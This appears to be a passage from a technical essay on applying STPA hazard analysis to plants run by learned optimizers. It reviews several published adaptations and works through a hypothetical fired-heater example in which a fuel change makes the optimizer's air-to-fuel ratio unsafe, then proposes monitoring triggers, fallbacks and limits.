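Engineers could run the same kind of experiment on the heat exchanger by varying the gain in a simulator from 2 to 8 °C per tonne of steam and recording the gain at which the optimizer starts to break the temperature limit. Suppose it operates safely up to a gain of 5. No instrument displays the gain the way a gauge displays wind, so the plant could enforce this maximum only by regularly measuring the gain with planned changes in steam.

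### Adding developers and network layers to the diagram

DeepSTPA, a method from Qi and colleagues, enlarges the control structure by adding loops for preparing data and for training, evaluating and deploying the model. For reinforcement learning, building the simulated environment and writing the reward replace data preparation as the first stage. The method treats developers as controllers at each stage, so the analyst can examine their decisions for unsafe control actions. It also divides the network into its layers, to trace a bad output to a particular part of the model.

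Their example is an automatic emergency braking system controlled by a deep Q-network, which estimates the future reward, or Q-value, of each possible action. The system usually takes the action with the highest estimate. The unsafe control actions they list include a developer writing an incomplete reward function, a layer extracting too little information from its input, and a gap between the estimated and true Q-values.

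A gap in Q-values is a wrong estimate of what will follow from an action, so ordinary STPA would put it in a loss scenario, as a reason why the car fails to brake. Qi and colleagues treat it as a control action, which is one step too early, and so they don't examine what the network gets wrong. For example, the network might predict that the car will stop as quickly on a wet road as on a dry one.

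They look instead for causes of the gap in general, such as poor generalization, rare rewards and inefficient use of training samples. Both the causes and the remedies could apply to almost any reinforcement learning system. One remedy is to replay stored experience during training, although their description of the training stage already includes a replay buffer.

The development loops are more useful for a plant. An analyst could write, "The engineers put a retrained optimizer into service when its training records mix data from before and after a valve replacement." This entry has a controller, a command and a context that someone can check against maintenance records. Plain STPA also allows it, since developers can be controllers in any control structure, but the survey suggests that analysts rarely include developers unless prompted.

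Qi and colleagues compared DeepSTPA with another team's published STPA of emergency braking. They rated DeepSTPA's coverage of hazards and causes as comprehensive and plain STPA's as partial, but rated DeepSTPA as slower, more expensive and more difficult. They made these ratings themselves and don't report how many additional hazards they found. The earlier analysis also covered a basic arrangement of sensors, controller and actuators without the Q-network, so the differences in ratings could come from the method, the system or both.

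### Process models that belong to people

In *From Silos to Systems*, Rismani, Dobbe and Moon applied STPA to a wider range of models: a linear regression model that warns of sepsis in premature babies, a reinforcement learning agent that sets insulin doses, and text-to-image generators that artists use for storyboards. They conclude that STPA's concepts and steps apply to AI but need "targeted adaptations," which they set out in a guideline called PHASE.

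Defining losses and system boundaries required the most adaptation of STPA, while identifying unsafe control actions required very little. The developers controlled the data and the design but had little control over what a model learned, so Rismani and colleagues drew the boundaries around development and use rather than around the model.

They also allow a component's role in the control diagram to change. A sepsis warning is advice if the doctor can ignore it, but it acts as a controller if the hospital requires doctors to follow it. Similarly, if managers reprimand operators who reject an optimizer's recommended setpoints, an analyst should treat the optimizer as a controller, even if its manual describes it as advisory.

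The insulin agent is the closest of the three to a plant optimizer. Rismani and colleagues give it a process model, which they describe as a map of the environment, and call the reward model its control algorithm. Neither label fits a trained policy well, because a policy may have no separate map, and a reward specifies the goal but not how to choose a dose based on a belief about blood sugar. Their example of a wrong process model in the loss scenarios is a doctor who doesn't understand why the sepsis alarm went off.

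PHASE adds a class of loss scenario that Rismani and colleagues consider unique to AI, in which retraining, updates or wider use change a system's behavior faster than its safeguards can adapt. A stale plant optimizer has the opposite problem, since the plant changes while the model stays the same. An analyst following this part of PHASE would consider software updates but might overlook changes in the plant, such as fouled tubes.

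In *Application of Systems Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) to the Mission Assurance*, Crombie and Byrne (2023) analyzed a language-processing system at the Aerospace Corporation. The system reads managers' weekly reports, picks out negative passages and flags similar ones about different customers, in case they share a risk. Crombie and Byrne identified 13 control structures and showed two in detail. In both, people hold the process model. In one, it is the model developer's belief about the language model's false positive rate.

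This study is unusual in counting the scenarios that involve process models. Crombie and Byrne give a total of 69 loss scenarios that lead to unsafe control actions, made up as follows:

- 39 from an inadequate control algorithm, an unsafe input from another controller, or a controller failure;
- 19 from flaws in a process model;
- 25 from inadequate feedback.

These add up to 83, not 69. Crombie and Byrne don't explain the difference of 14. They may have counted 14 scenarios under both process model flaws and inadequate feedback, which would make sense because missing feedback often causes process model flaws. The total could also be out of date. Their 86 other scenarios, which concern problems in the controlled process and control actions that go wrong after the controller issues them, add up correctly.

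Process model flaws account for either 28% or 23% of the scenarios behind unsafe control actions, depending on which total is right. Neither figure is a good measure of how common such flaws are in practice, because the proportions partly reflect the checklist the analysts used. The 39 scenarios in the first group consist of exactly three for each control structure, one for each checklist heading.

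Other studies also focus on the people around a model. *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (2025) analyzes what could go wrong when data scientists modify language models that call other software. Barrett and colleagues use the example of an intelligence agency that monitors chats with AI agents.

The people around a plant optimizer deserve this attention because they decide when to retrain it or switch it off. But the optimizer also has its own model of the plant, and an accident may require errors in both that model and people's beliefs about the optimizer. For example, the optimizer uses a gain of 4 °C per tonne when the real gain is 6, and it stays in service because an engineer believes that someone checked the gain after the last change in flow. An analyst who records only the engineer's error will probably recommend a better checking procedure without specifying that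 it must cover the gain.

### A safety filter's own process model

Another way to avoid analyzing a network's process model is to check its commands before they take effect. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control System* (Hobbs, Heiner and colleagues, 2022) applied STPA to a hypothetical flight test in which a neural network would fly an aircraft into formation with a piloted one, while a separate filter would prevent collisions and keep the network's aircraft inside a permitted area. The paper treats the process model as an optional detail of a control structure.

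The filter chooses the command *u* that is closest to the network's command while satisfying

*a*(*x*) + *b*(*x*)*u* + *α*(*h*(*x*)) ≥ 0.

Here *x* is the state of the aircraft and *h* is the safety margin, such as the spare distance between the two aircraft. The first term is how fast the margin would change with no command, and *b* is the command's effect on that rate. The last term, *α*, lets the margin shrink quickly when it is large and stops it from shrinking when it reaches zero.

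In STPA terms, *b* is a response belief. The filter can compensate for the network's false beliefs only if its own are accurate. Suppose engineers give the heat exchanger a simple filter that assumes a gain of 4 °C per tonne. With the outlet at 140 °C and a limit of 150 °C, the filter would allow up to 2.5 more tonnes of steam. If the true gain were 6 °C per tonne, that much steam would raise the outlet to 155 °C. An analyst can inspect the filter's gain much more easily than a network's weights, but the gain can become outdated in the same way.

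The test aircraft would also have had safety trips, which switch off the experimental controller, and a human pilot ready to take over. A trip that responds to a measured limit doesn't have to predict the effect of a command, so it doesn't depend on the gain. But engineers have to set the limit so that the trip acts early enough for the aircraft, or the exchanger, to recover.

### Scenarios closest to a plant optimizer

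*Hazard Analysis for Self-Adaptive Systems Using System-Theoretic Process Analysis* (Diemert and Weber, 2023) is the published work that comes closest to covering a supervisory optimizer, though it is not about neural networks. It studies systems in which one layer of software monitors another and changes its settings, and it treats the upper layer's stored knowledge as its process model. This knowledge can include both state beliefs, about the present state of the lower layer and its surroundings, and response beliefs, in the form of models that predict the effects of changing the lower layer's settings.

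In one of their loss scenarios, a sensor on an underwater vehicle slows down, and the upper layer receives correct information about the change. But that layer's model of how the sensor's accuracy depends on the vehicle's speed is wrong, so it chooses too high a speed and the vehicle records inaccurate data. This is the same kind of error as using the wrong gain for the exchanger when the readings are correct, except that an engineer could look up the vehicle's stored model and correct it.

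Diemert and Weber also classify systems by when engineers can show that a new setting is safe. Some systems choose only from settings that engineers have already shown to be safe under all conditions, and others from settings that are safe under known conditions. Systems in the most demanding class have to assess new settings while running. BCOOLER, the building optimizer that screened up to 100,000 combinations of settings with its own predictions, would belong to this class. For such systems, Diemert and Weber tell analysts to consider whether the upper layer might trigger its fail-safe settings too late or not at all.

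Researchers have also applied STPA to process plants with conventional controllers. Larit, Zennir and Rodriguez (2025), in *Hazard Analysis with STPA Methods*, studied continuous casting at a steel plant in Algeria. Molten steel flows into a mould, and driven rolls pull the solidifying strand out below. A PID loop adjusts the speed of the rolls to keep the steel in the mould at the right level. Larit and colleagues identified 16 unsafe control actions and 33 loss scenarios, most of them involving faulty sensors, software errors, delays, hardware failures or operator mistakes.

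None of the 33 scenarios involves a wrong model of how the level responds to the speed. Yet the plant's controller holds several tables of PID tuning constants, and the casting recipe selects one for each product. If the recipe selected the wrong table, the loop would have a wrong model of that response even with a perfect level sensor. If analysts can overlook such a model when it is written in a table, they are at least as likely to overlook it in a network.

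### What scenario counts can show

Several of these studies present their results as counts.

| System | Unsafe control actions | Loss scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Water heater (Diemert and Weber) | 8 | 12 |
| Wireless sensor network (Diemert and Weber) | 29 | 33 |
| Underwater vehicle (Diemert and Weber) | 45 | 60 |
| Steel casting (Larit and colleagues) | 16 | 33 |
| Language processing (Crombie and Byrne) | Not stated | 155, using their totals |

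The counts depend heavily on when the analyst stops. Diemert and Weber note that the number of possible loss scenarios grows combinatorially, and say they wrote only one or two for context. If they had written five for each unsafe control action, the underwater vehicle analysis would have contained 225 scenarios, but the higher count would not have made the vehicle safer.

Counting an analysis's results also doesn't reveal the mistakes in them. Larit and colleagues swap two hazards, linking a failure to prevent overflow to the hazard of a low steel level and a failure to prevent a low level to the hazard of overflow. Their list of safety requirements refers to a 34th loss scenario that doesn't exist, and it prescribes operator training for a hardware failure in the emergency closing system. They acknowledge that they haven't tested their proposed safeguards by simulation or experiment.

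Most of the other studies are demonstrations by the people who developed the method. They show that an analyst can complete an STPA of a system with a trained model, and some of the scenarios are useful, but they can't show that the new version finds more real problems than plain STPA. Of these studies, only Qi and colleagues report a comparison with plain STPA, and they graded the results themselves. None of the studies measures whether an analysis prevented accidents.

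It is also unclear whether two teams would reach the same results. Rismani and colleagues recommend having several analysts work on the same system and compare their lists. Diemert and Weber suggest a controlled trial comparing a group that uses plain STPA with one that uses their extension, based on the number of unsafe control actions and scenarios, the complexity of the diagrams and the effort involved.

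A trial of STPA on learned optimizers could count the planted errors each team finds and its false alarms, which would be a better measure than the length of its list. Engineers could build simulated plants whose optimizers have known errors in their process models, such as a gain learned only at full flow or a sensor offset that later disappears. They would give every team the same design documents, training records and plant changes, but prompt only half the teams to look for errors in how the optimizer models the plant's response. Ten planted errors and one team in each group would be too few, because a result of eight against five could easily be due to chance.

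## A worked analysis of a fired heater after a fuel change

A fired heater burns gas in an enclosed chamber, the firebox, to heat oil or another fluid flowing through tubes. The heater, optimizer and fuel change in this example are hypothetical, but the combustion chemistry and safety guidance are real. Figures without a named source are invented or calculated.

The heater burns natural gas, treated here as pure methane, and a fan supplies the air. A temperature controller adjusts the fuel flow to hold the fluid's outlet temperature. The trade magazine Chemical Engineering describes this arrangement as the core of essentially all such systems. A ratio controller then adjusts the air to match the fuel. The optimizer, trained on two years of plant history, writes the air-to-fuel ratio setpoint every five minutes to minimize fuel use.

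### From the loss to the unsafe command

The losses are injuries to workers and damage to the heater, and the hazard is unburned fuel in the firebox, which refinery staff call flooding. *Fired Heater Flooding* (Baukal, Basquez and colleagues, 2017) describes an incident in which operators went out to check the flames, smelled gas and saw an explosion blow open the heater's wall. The carbon monoxide analyzer was out of service, the shift handover notes didn't mention this, and the low-oxygen alarm was set too low.

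Unburned fuel can also ignite away from the burners, which is called afterburning. This probably happened at a renewable diesel plant in Martinez, California, in November 2023. The US Chemical Safety Board found that cover plates were blocking the air to two of the four lit burners, and some of their fuel probably rose unburned and ignited among the tubes higher up (*Fired Heater Tube Rupture and Fire at Marathon Martinez Renewables Facility*, 2025). An open valve was also diverting much of the fluid that should have cooled the tubes. A tube ruptured, and the fire gave a worker third-degree burns over more than 80% of his body. Neither an optimizer nor a fuel change caused this accident, so it supports only the last part of the example, from unburned fuel to harm.

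STPA assumes the worst case, so the analysis keeps this hazard even though not everyone considers it so serious. An engineer at the consultancy Kenexis argues that gas in a fuel-rich firebox burns only as fast as fresh air can mix with it, and has seen damage only to dampers and air inlets, but the blown-out wall is a counterexample.

The unsafe control action is that the optimizer keeps or lowers the air-to-fuel ratio when the heater needs a higher one to burn its fuel completely. Keeping the ratio counts as unsafe because the optimizer doesn't give a command that safety requires.

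### How much air the new fuel needs

One volume of methane needs two volumes of oxygen, or about 9.52 volumes of air. Fuel and air never mix perfectly, so heaters run with some excess. With 15% excess, the ratio is

9.52 × 1.15 = 10.95.

Propane needs 23.8 volumes of air, according to the reference site Engineering ToolBox. Suppose the unit that recovers propane for sale shuts down, and the site sends the propane into its fuel gas instead. If the fuel becomes 20% propane by volume, it needs

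0.8 × 9.52 + 0.2 × 23.8 = 12.4

volumes of air. At the old ratio of 10.95, the heater gets about 12% too little.

| Propane in the fuel | Air needed per volume of fuel | Air supplied, compared with need | Oxygen left in the flue gas |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 9.52 | 15% too much | 2.5% |
| 2% | 9.81 | 12% too much | 2.0% |
| 5% | 10.2 | 7% too much | 1.3% |
| 10% | 10.95 | Exactly enough | 0% |
| 20% | 12.4 | 12% too little | 0% |

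The oxygen column assumes perfect mixing and counts the water vapor in the flue gas.

Losing a light gas from the fuel has the same effect as adding a heavy one. Baukal and colleagues list a sudden loss of hydrogen among the causes of flooding. Hydrogen needs only 2.39 volumes of air per volume of gas, according to ASHRAE's *Combustion and Fuels*. A fuel of 30% hydrogen and 70% methane therefore needs 7.38 volumes of air per volume of fuel, and losing the hydrogen raises that requirement by 29%.

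All of this assumes that the fuel meter reports true volume, and many don't. King, in *Practical Process Control Part 17*, explains that the common orifice meter infers flow from a pressure drop and needs the right molecular weight. The new fuel is about 35% denser than methane. An orifice meter still set for methane would read √1.35 = 1.16 times the true volume, so the ratio controller would supply 16% more air than intended. That is 12.7 volumes per volume of fuel, slightly more than the fuel needs. The meter's error would protect the heater by chance, and engineers who installed a more accurate meter would unknowingly remove that protection.

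A ratio set by mass is safer still, and would leave the heater with 19% excess air after the same fuel change. AIChE's *Reducing Energy Costs and Emissions with Combustion Control* recommends controlling fuel by its mass flow or energy content. The designers should consider this first, because it removes most of the problem without relying on what the optimizer has learned. The rest of the example assumes the heater keeps its volume meter.

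### Why cutting air stops saving fuel

When a heater has excess air, lowering the air-to-fuel ratio saves fuel because the heater wastes less heat on air that goes up the stack. Once air is short, lowering the ratio further leaves fuel unburned and wastes heat. *Understanding control hazards in fired-heater operations* (Lieberman, 2018) describes an operator who accidentally turned on a third air blower at an old refinery heater. The outlet temperature jumped from 680 °F to 720 °F with no change in fuel, which meant the heater had been short of air.

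A rough calculation shows what happens in the constructed heater. For these fuels, the heat released is nearly proportional to the oxygen consumed. Suppose the heater was burning 100 units of methane a minute, supplied with 1,095 units of air and consuming 952. When the 20% propane arrives, the burners can use all 1,095 units of air, so they release up to 15% more heat. The outlet warms, the temperature controller cuts the fuel, and the air falls with it. The heater settles at 952 units of air and

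952 / 10.95 = 87

units of fuel. Fully burned, 77 units would have been enough, so the equivalent of 10 units leaves the burners unburned or partly burned.

The outlet is back at its target temperature, and the fuel meter reads 13% less than before. An optimizer rewarded for using less fuel by volume would score this as a success. Because each unit of the new fuel carries more energy, there has been no sudden drop in outlet temperature, which Baukal and colleagues list as a sign of flooding.

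The next table shows, for different ratios, how much fuel the heater then needs to hold its outlet temperature. The figures exclude the heat that excess air carries away.

| Air-to-fuel ratio | Fuel needed | Share of fuel left unburned |
|---|---|---|
| 14.2 | 77 | 0% |
| 12.4 | 77 | 0% |
| 10.95 | 87 | 12% |
| 10.5 | 91 | 15% |
| 10.0 | 95 | 19% |

If the optimizer lowers the ratio from 10.95 to 10.5 to save fuel, the temperature controller has to add fuel to make up for the lost heat. More of that fuel also goes unburned.

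The outlet temperature stays on target only while the air can increase with the fuel. If the damper sticks or the fan reaches its limit, extra fuel releases no more heat and cools the firebox. The temperature controller responds to the falling temperature by adding more fuel. Lieberman describes this loop in detail, and Baukal and colleagues quote a similar account from the American Petroleum Institute's burner standard. According to the standard, controls that limit fuel based on air flow and air based on fuel flow can prevent this loop on heaters with fans. But those controls use the air-to-fuel ratio setpoint, so if it is 12% too low, they will keep the heater 12% short of air even when they work correctly.

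Adding air, the obvious remedy, is dangerous once unburned fuel has built up. Lieberman writes that suddenly opening the air inlets has made heaters explode and killed people. Operators should first reduce the fuel by hand until the outlet temperature starts to fall, and only then add air. In the constructed heater, the temperature starts to fall when the fuel has dropped from 87 units to 77.

### Five explanations for the same command

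The scenarios explain why the optimizer might keep the ratio at 10.95 or lower it. They cover several possible designs because the analyst doesn't yet know all of the optimizer's inputs.

The optimizer has no fuel composition input, so it acts as if the fuel were still methane. If it has no oxygen reading either, the main change in its inputs is a lower fuel flow, which looks like lower demand for heat. The developers left composition out because it barely changed during the two years of plant history and so didn't improve predictions. Adding the input now wouldn't be enough, because the network has no records from which to learn the effect of a change in composition. The designers should calculate the air requirement outside the network, using the formula above.

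Other designs do include the oxygen reading. *The reading correctly falls to zero, but the optimizer leaves the ratio alone because its training data contains no such readings from real combustion.* Suppose the only readings below 1% in the plant history came from technicians calibrating the analyzer. The heater was running normally each time and operators rightly changed nothing, so the network learned to take no action when the reading is very low. The developers need to remove the calibration records from the training data and give the optimizer a separate signal showing whether the analyzer is in service.

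A wrong belief about how the heater responds could also explain the command. *The optimizer lowers the ratio because it predicts that less air will save fuel.* This was true throughout the training records, since operators never deliberately ran the heater short of air. The belief was always false in the fuel-rich region, but it did no harm until the fuel change moved the heater there. Building the usual sign of the response into the network would make this error permanent, as it would for a distillation column that can flood.

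New burners could lead to the same command without any change of fuel. *The optimizer keeps a ratio that suited the old burners, but the new ones mix fuel and air less well.* Suppose the old burners needed 10% excess air for complete combustion and the new ones need 20%. Methane now needs a ratio of 11.4, so the optimizer's 10.95 is too low. The oxygen reading is still about 2.5%. Lieberman has seen the oxygen level that gives the most heat vary from 0.5% to over 6%, depending on how well the burners mix fuel and air. The optimizer keeps the old ratio because the burner project's acceptance tests covered emissions and heat output but didn't cover the optimizer. Fouling can have the same effect more slowly. The consultancy Becht reports that variations in fuel gas are increasingly fouling burners, and that some teams notice only after performance starts to slip.

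In the last scenario, *the optimizer stays in service because nobody tells its maintainers about the fuel change or enters it in the optimizer's settings.* The staff who reroute the propane use existing pipes and valves, so the site's change procedure, which covers only new equipment, does not apply. The board operators learn of the change but think the optimizer adjusts itself. Its maintainers work for a vendor and receive no notice. The site can fix this by treating a new fuel source as a change that needs approval, and by naming the person who must suspend the optimizer before the fuel changes.

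Thomas separates scenarios in which a controller's input correctly shows the unsafe condition from those in which it doesn't. A better sensor helps only in the second case. Here, an analyzer would detect the propane, but an optimizer that ignores a correct zero reading needs different training or a rule outside the network. Thomas also considers what could go wrong after a safe command. In this heater, the optimizer could command an increase in the ratio to 14.2, but a stuck damper could keep the airflow unchanged.

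### Listing the beliefs behind a command

The analysis so far follows a procedure that works for other commands and other plants:

1. Write down everything that must be true for the command to be safe.
2. Find where the optimizer holds each belief: its weights, its inputs or memory, its designers' choices, or the people around it.
3. Name the plant changes that would make the belief false, and check whether it was ever true everywhere the plant can go.
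4. Ask which signal would reveal the error, and whether it would arrive before the harm.
5. Test the belief by changing an input or the simulated plant, and compare the new command with a safe one.

The procedure also works for a policy, because the first step is only to identify what the command depends on. The table shows the first four steps for the command "keep the ratio at 10.95."

| What must be true | Where the belief is held | What would make it false | What would reveal it, and how soon |
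|---|---|---|---|
| The fuel needs no more than 10.95 volumes of air | Weights, if composition is not an input | More propane, or less hydrogen | A fuel analyzer upstream, before the gas arrives; firebox oxygen, soon after |
| The oxygen reading describes the firebox | Inputs | Air leaks, drift or calibration | A second analyzer, if the two disagree |
| The burners can burn the fuel completely with 15% excess air | Weights and the minimum ratio | New burners or fouled tips | Combustibles in the firebox, once combustion worsens |
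| The fuel meter reports true volume | The designers' choice of units | A different meter or density setting | The work order, before the meter returns to service |
| Air follows fuel | The ratio controller beneath the optimizer | A stuck damper or a fan at its limit | Measured air flow, within seconds |
| Someone will report a fuel change | The maintainers' own beliefs | Propane routed through existing pipes | A change notice, if the procedure requires one |

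For the command "lower the ratio," the analyst adds the assumption that less air saves fuel. This assumption can be false even if the plant's equipment hasn't changed, because it was never true when the air was below the required amount.

AFPM, a US refining trade association, lists most of the necessary instruments in its advice on heater efficiency: a fuel analyzer, air and fuel flow meters, and analyzers for oxygen, combustibles and carbon monoxide. A plant may already have these instruments but not connect them to the optimizer. The heater at Martinez had a combustibles analyzer in the right place, but its readings appeared only on a panel beside the heater and nobody recorded them.

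Whether a signal comes soon enough depends on how fast the fuel changes. If the propane share rises by two percentage points a minute, the oxygen falls from 2.5% to 2.0% in the first minute and reaches zero after five. An oxygen analyzer with a 30-second delay and an alarm at 2.0% leaves about three and a half minutes to act. A laboratory-style analyzer that reports every ten minutes could miss the whole change, and the optimizer runs only every five minutes.

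If someone opens a valve and the fuel goes straight to 20% propane, the firebox runs short of air as soon as the new gas arrives, so only a signal from upstream can help. If the gas takes two minutes to reach the burners and the fuel analyzer takes one minute to give a reading, the controls have a minute to raise the air. Adding air then is safe because no unburned fuel has built up yet.

For the last step, engineers can start with recorded readings and no simulator. They lower the oxygen reading from 2.5% to 0.5% and leave everything else unchanged. The optimizer should then recommend a higher ratio. If it doesn't, they have found one of the scenarios above without putting the heater at risk. Because the altered readings may be physically inconsistent with each other, engineers should confirm any odd result in a simulation.

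The simulated tests change the plant itself, and the sensor readings change as a result. In one test, engineers raise the propane share to 20%. To keep 15% excess air with this fuel, the optimizer should raise the air-to-fuel ratio to about 14.2. In a separate test, they give the burners a higher air requirement, much as RL-STPA adds wind and sensor noise to a drone's flight. They also start one test with the heater already short of air to see whether the optimizer adds air or cuts it further. The simulator must model incomplete combustion. If it assumes all the fuel burns, it will show savings at every cut in air, and the optimizer will pass even though the same assumption makes it unsafe.

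### Triggers for withdrawal, retesting and retraining

The requirements should state what the plant measures and what happens in response, which "Monitor the model for drift" leaves out. Leveson and Thomas recommend recording how and when someone will check each assumption and what to do if it fails. They want the response planned in advance because people tend to explain away warnings that conflict with other goals. They also suggest that someone outside the project may need to be responsible for acting, which makes sense when the team running the optimizer is judged by the fuel it saves.

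The values in the table are for the constructed heater, and a real heater's specialists would have to set their own.

| Trigger | Required response |
|---|---|
| The fuel analyzer shows a higher air requirement | The ratio controller raises its minimum ratio to 1.15 times the new requirement before the gas reaches the burners |
| The fuel analyzer gives no valid reading for one minute, while oxygen and combustibles are normal | The plant withdraws the optimizer's permission to write setpoints and gradually raises the ratio to 14.2 |
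| Firebox oxygen falls below 2%, or combustibles exceed 1,000 parts per million | The plant withdraws the optimizer, holds the air steady and slowly reduces the fuel; everyone stays away from the heater |
| Anyone works on the burners, fuel meter, damper or oxygen analyzer, or plans a fuel outside the training range | The optimizer stays off until it passes the input and simulation tests again |
| The optimizer fails one of those tests, or a small planned cut in air increases fuel use | Engineers find the cause, retrain if the model is wrong, and repeat every test |

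The trigger values have some basis in practice. Baukal and colleagues give oxygen below 0.5% or combustibles above 1,000 parts per million as the first indications of possible flooding. At Martinez, the controls were set to sound an alarm at 2.5% oxygen and cut the fuel automatically at 2.0%, while the company's standard set the combustibles alarm at 1,500 parts per million. The constructed heater normally runs at 2.5% oxygen, the same level as the Martinez alarm, so its owner might have to give up some of the fuel saving to avoid constant alarms.

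The two fallbacks must be different. Raising the ratio is a sensible precaution while the fuel is burning completely, but doing so after flooding could cause the explosion that the fallback is meant to prevent. The designers should analyze the fallback for unsafe control actions too. In the flooded heater, holding the air at 952 units and reducing the fuel from 87 to 67 units would restore 15% excess air. This step requires overriding the ratio controller, which would otherwise cut the air along with the fuel.

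Baukal and colleagues advise against shutting down a flooded heater unless the burners go out, in which case operators should cut the fuel completely. The CSB recommends a remote shutdown as one possible response when tubes overheat beyond their safe limits. Flooding and overheated tubes can occur together, so the heater's specialists, not the optimizer, must decide beforehand which instruction applies.

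Retraining on a week of records with the new fuel at a safe air-fuel ratio will teach the network about propane but still not about a shortage of air. The engineers can get examples of air shortage from a simulator or enforce the air limit outside the network. A named person should switch the optimizer back on only after the tests pass with the new fuel, the old fuel and a change between them.

### What the list can miss

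An analyst can never know the list is complete, and the example shows how easy it is to miss an entry. The density error in an orifice meter determines whether the heater gets enough air, yet the command "keep the ratio" gives an analyst no reason to check the meter's design. The Martinez accident reveals another gap, since the table includes the belief that air follows fuel but not the belief that air reaches the lit burners. With cover plates on two burners, the total air flow could look normal while those burners ran short of air.

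A listed entry can also be wrong. Before the Martinez plant started up, its hazard analysis team considered the valve that later diverted the flow but recorded no hazardous consequences. CSB concluded that the team expected an open valve to send extra material toward the heater, when it actually let material flow away. The team had no hydraulic analysis to correct this false response belief. The company had circulated a warning after a similar diversion at its Detroit refinery in 2018.

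Reviewers can use Thomas's four scenario classes to look for gaps by checking whether the analysis covers the controller, its feedback, the path of its commands and the plant itself. Thomas reports that the process found overlooked scenarios in every application so far. That is encouraging, but Thomas developed the method, and finding more scenarios doesn't show that none remain. A team that covers all four classes can still miss a scenario if it doesn't know how a particular meter works.

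Safeguards that don't depend on the list are therefore worth having. A combustibles analyzer can detect unburned fuel whether the cause is propane, worn burners or something nobody thought of, provided it samples the right part of the firebox. After the accident, the Martinez plant installed a laser analyzer for this purpose. CSB's *Board Action Report* (2025) says the system continuously monitors oxygen, carbon monoxide and methane and automatically adjusts conditions in the heater. The plant also added alarms on the fuel gas's hydrogen content, because the company found that changes in hydrogen content had contributed to unstable flames.

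The list should also change with experience. After any incident that no indicator predicted, Leveson and Thomas advise asking whether the team had missed the right indicator or had identified it but failed to check it. A missed indicator calls for a new entry, and an unchecked one calls for a change in who does the checking.

### Whether fixed limits would be enough

The constructed heater should have hard limits on the optimizer's commands, because fixed limits are simple and work with any network. But engineers still need to list the optimizer's assumptions about the process, because a limit on the ratio also depends on an assumption about the fuel. A minimum of 10.95 is safe for methane but allows the unsafe command in this example.

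The limit could instead cover the richest expected fuel. With 20% propane and 15% excess air, the minimum would be 14.2, which is 49% excess air for ordinary methane. If the stack gas leaves at 260 °C, heating the additional air takes about 3% more fuel, which could easily cancel the optimizer's savings. The limit would also fail if the propane share went well above 20%, so somebody still has to ask which fuels the site might burn before choosing it.

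A limit on oxygen is better because it responds to the fuel that arrives. In the gradual change described earlier, a fuel cut at 2.0% oxygen would act when the fuel was only 2% propane, long before the air ran short. If the analyzer is accurate and fast, this one limit would prevent most of the gradual fuel-change scenarios, whatever the network had learned.

It would not prevent the scenario with new burners, which leave fuel unburned at 2.5% oxygen. It also fails if the analyzer sits in the stack and air leaks in below it. If leaked air makes up 12% of the stack gas, the analyzer can read 2.5% while the firebox has no spare oxygen. Similarly, the heater with the third blower had burners short of air while its stack analyzer showed more than 3% oxygen, the plant manager's target, and Lieberman suspected leaks. At Martinez, neither the firebox analyzer nor the stack analyzer detected low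 oxygen before the tube ruptured, so the automatic fuel cut never triggered.

The plant enforces the limits every second, while the list of beliefs helps engineers choose which variables to limit, where to put the sensors and when to reconsider the limits' values. Lieberman advises rechecking a heater's oxygen target periodically, with the fuel on manual control, because the right value changes with the burners. For the constructed heater, the engineers should recheck the target after the burner replacement and before they let the optimizer write another setpoint.
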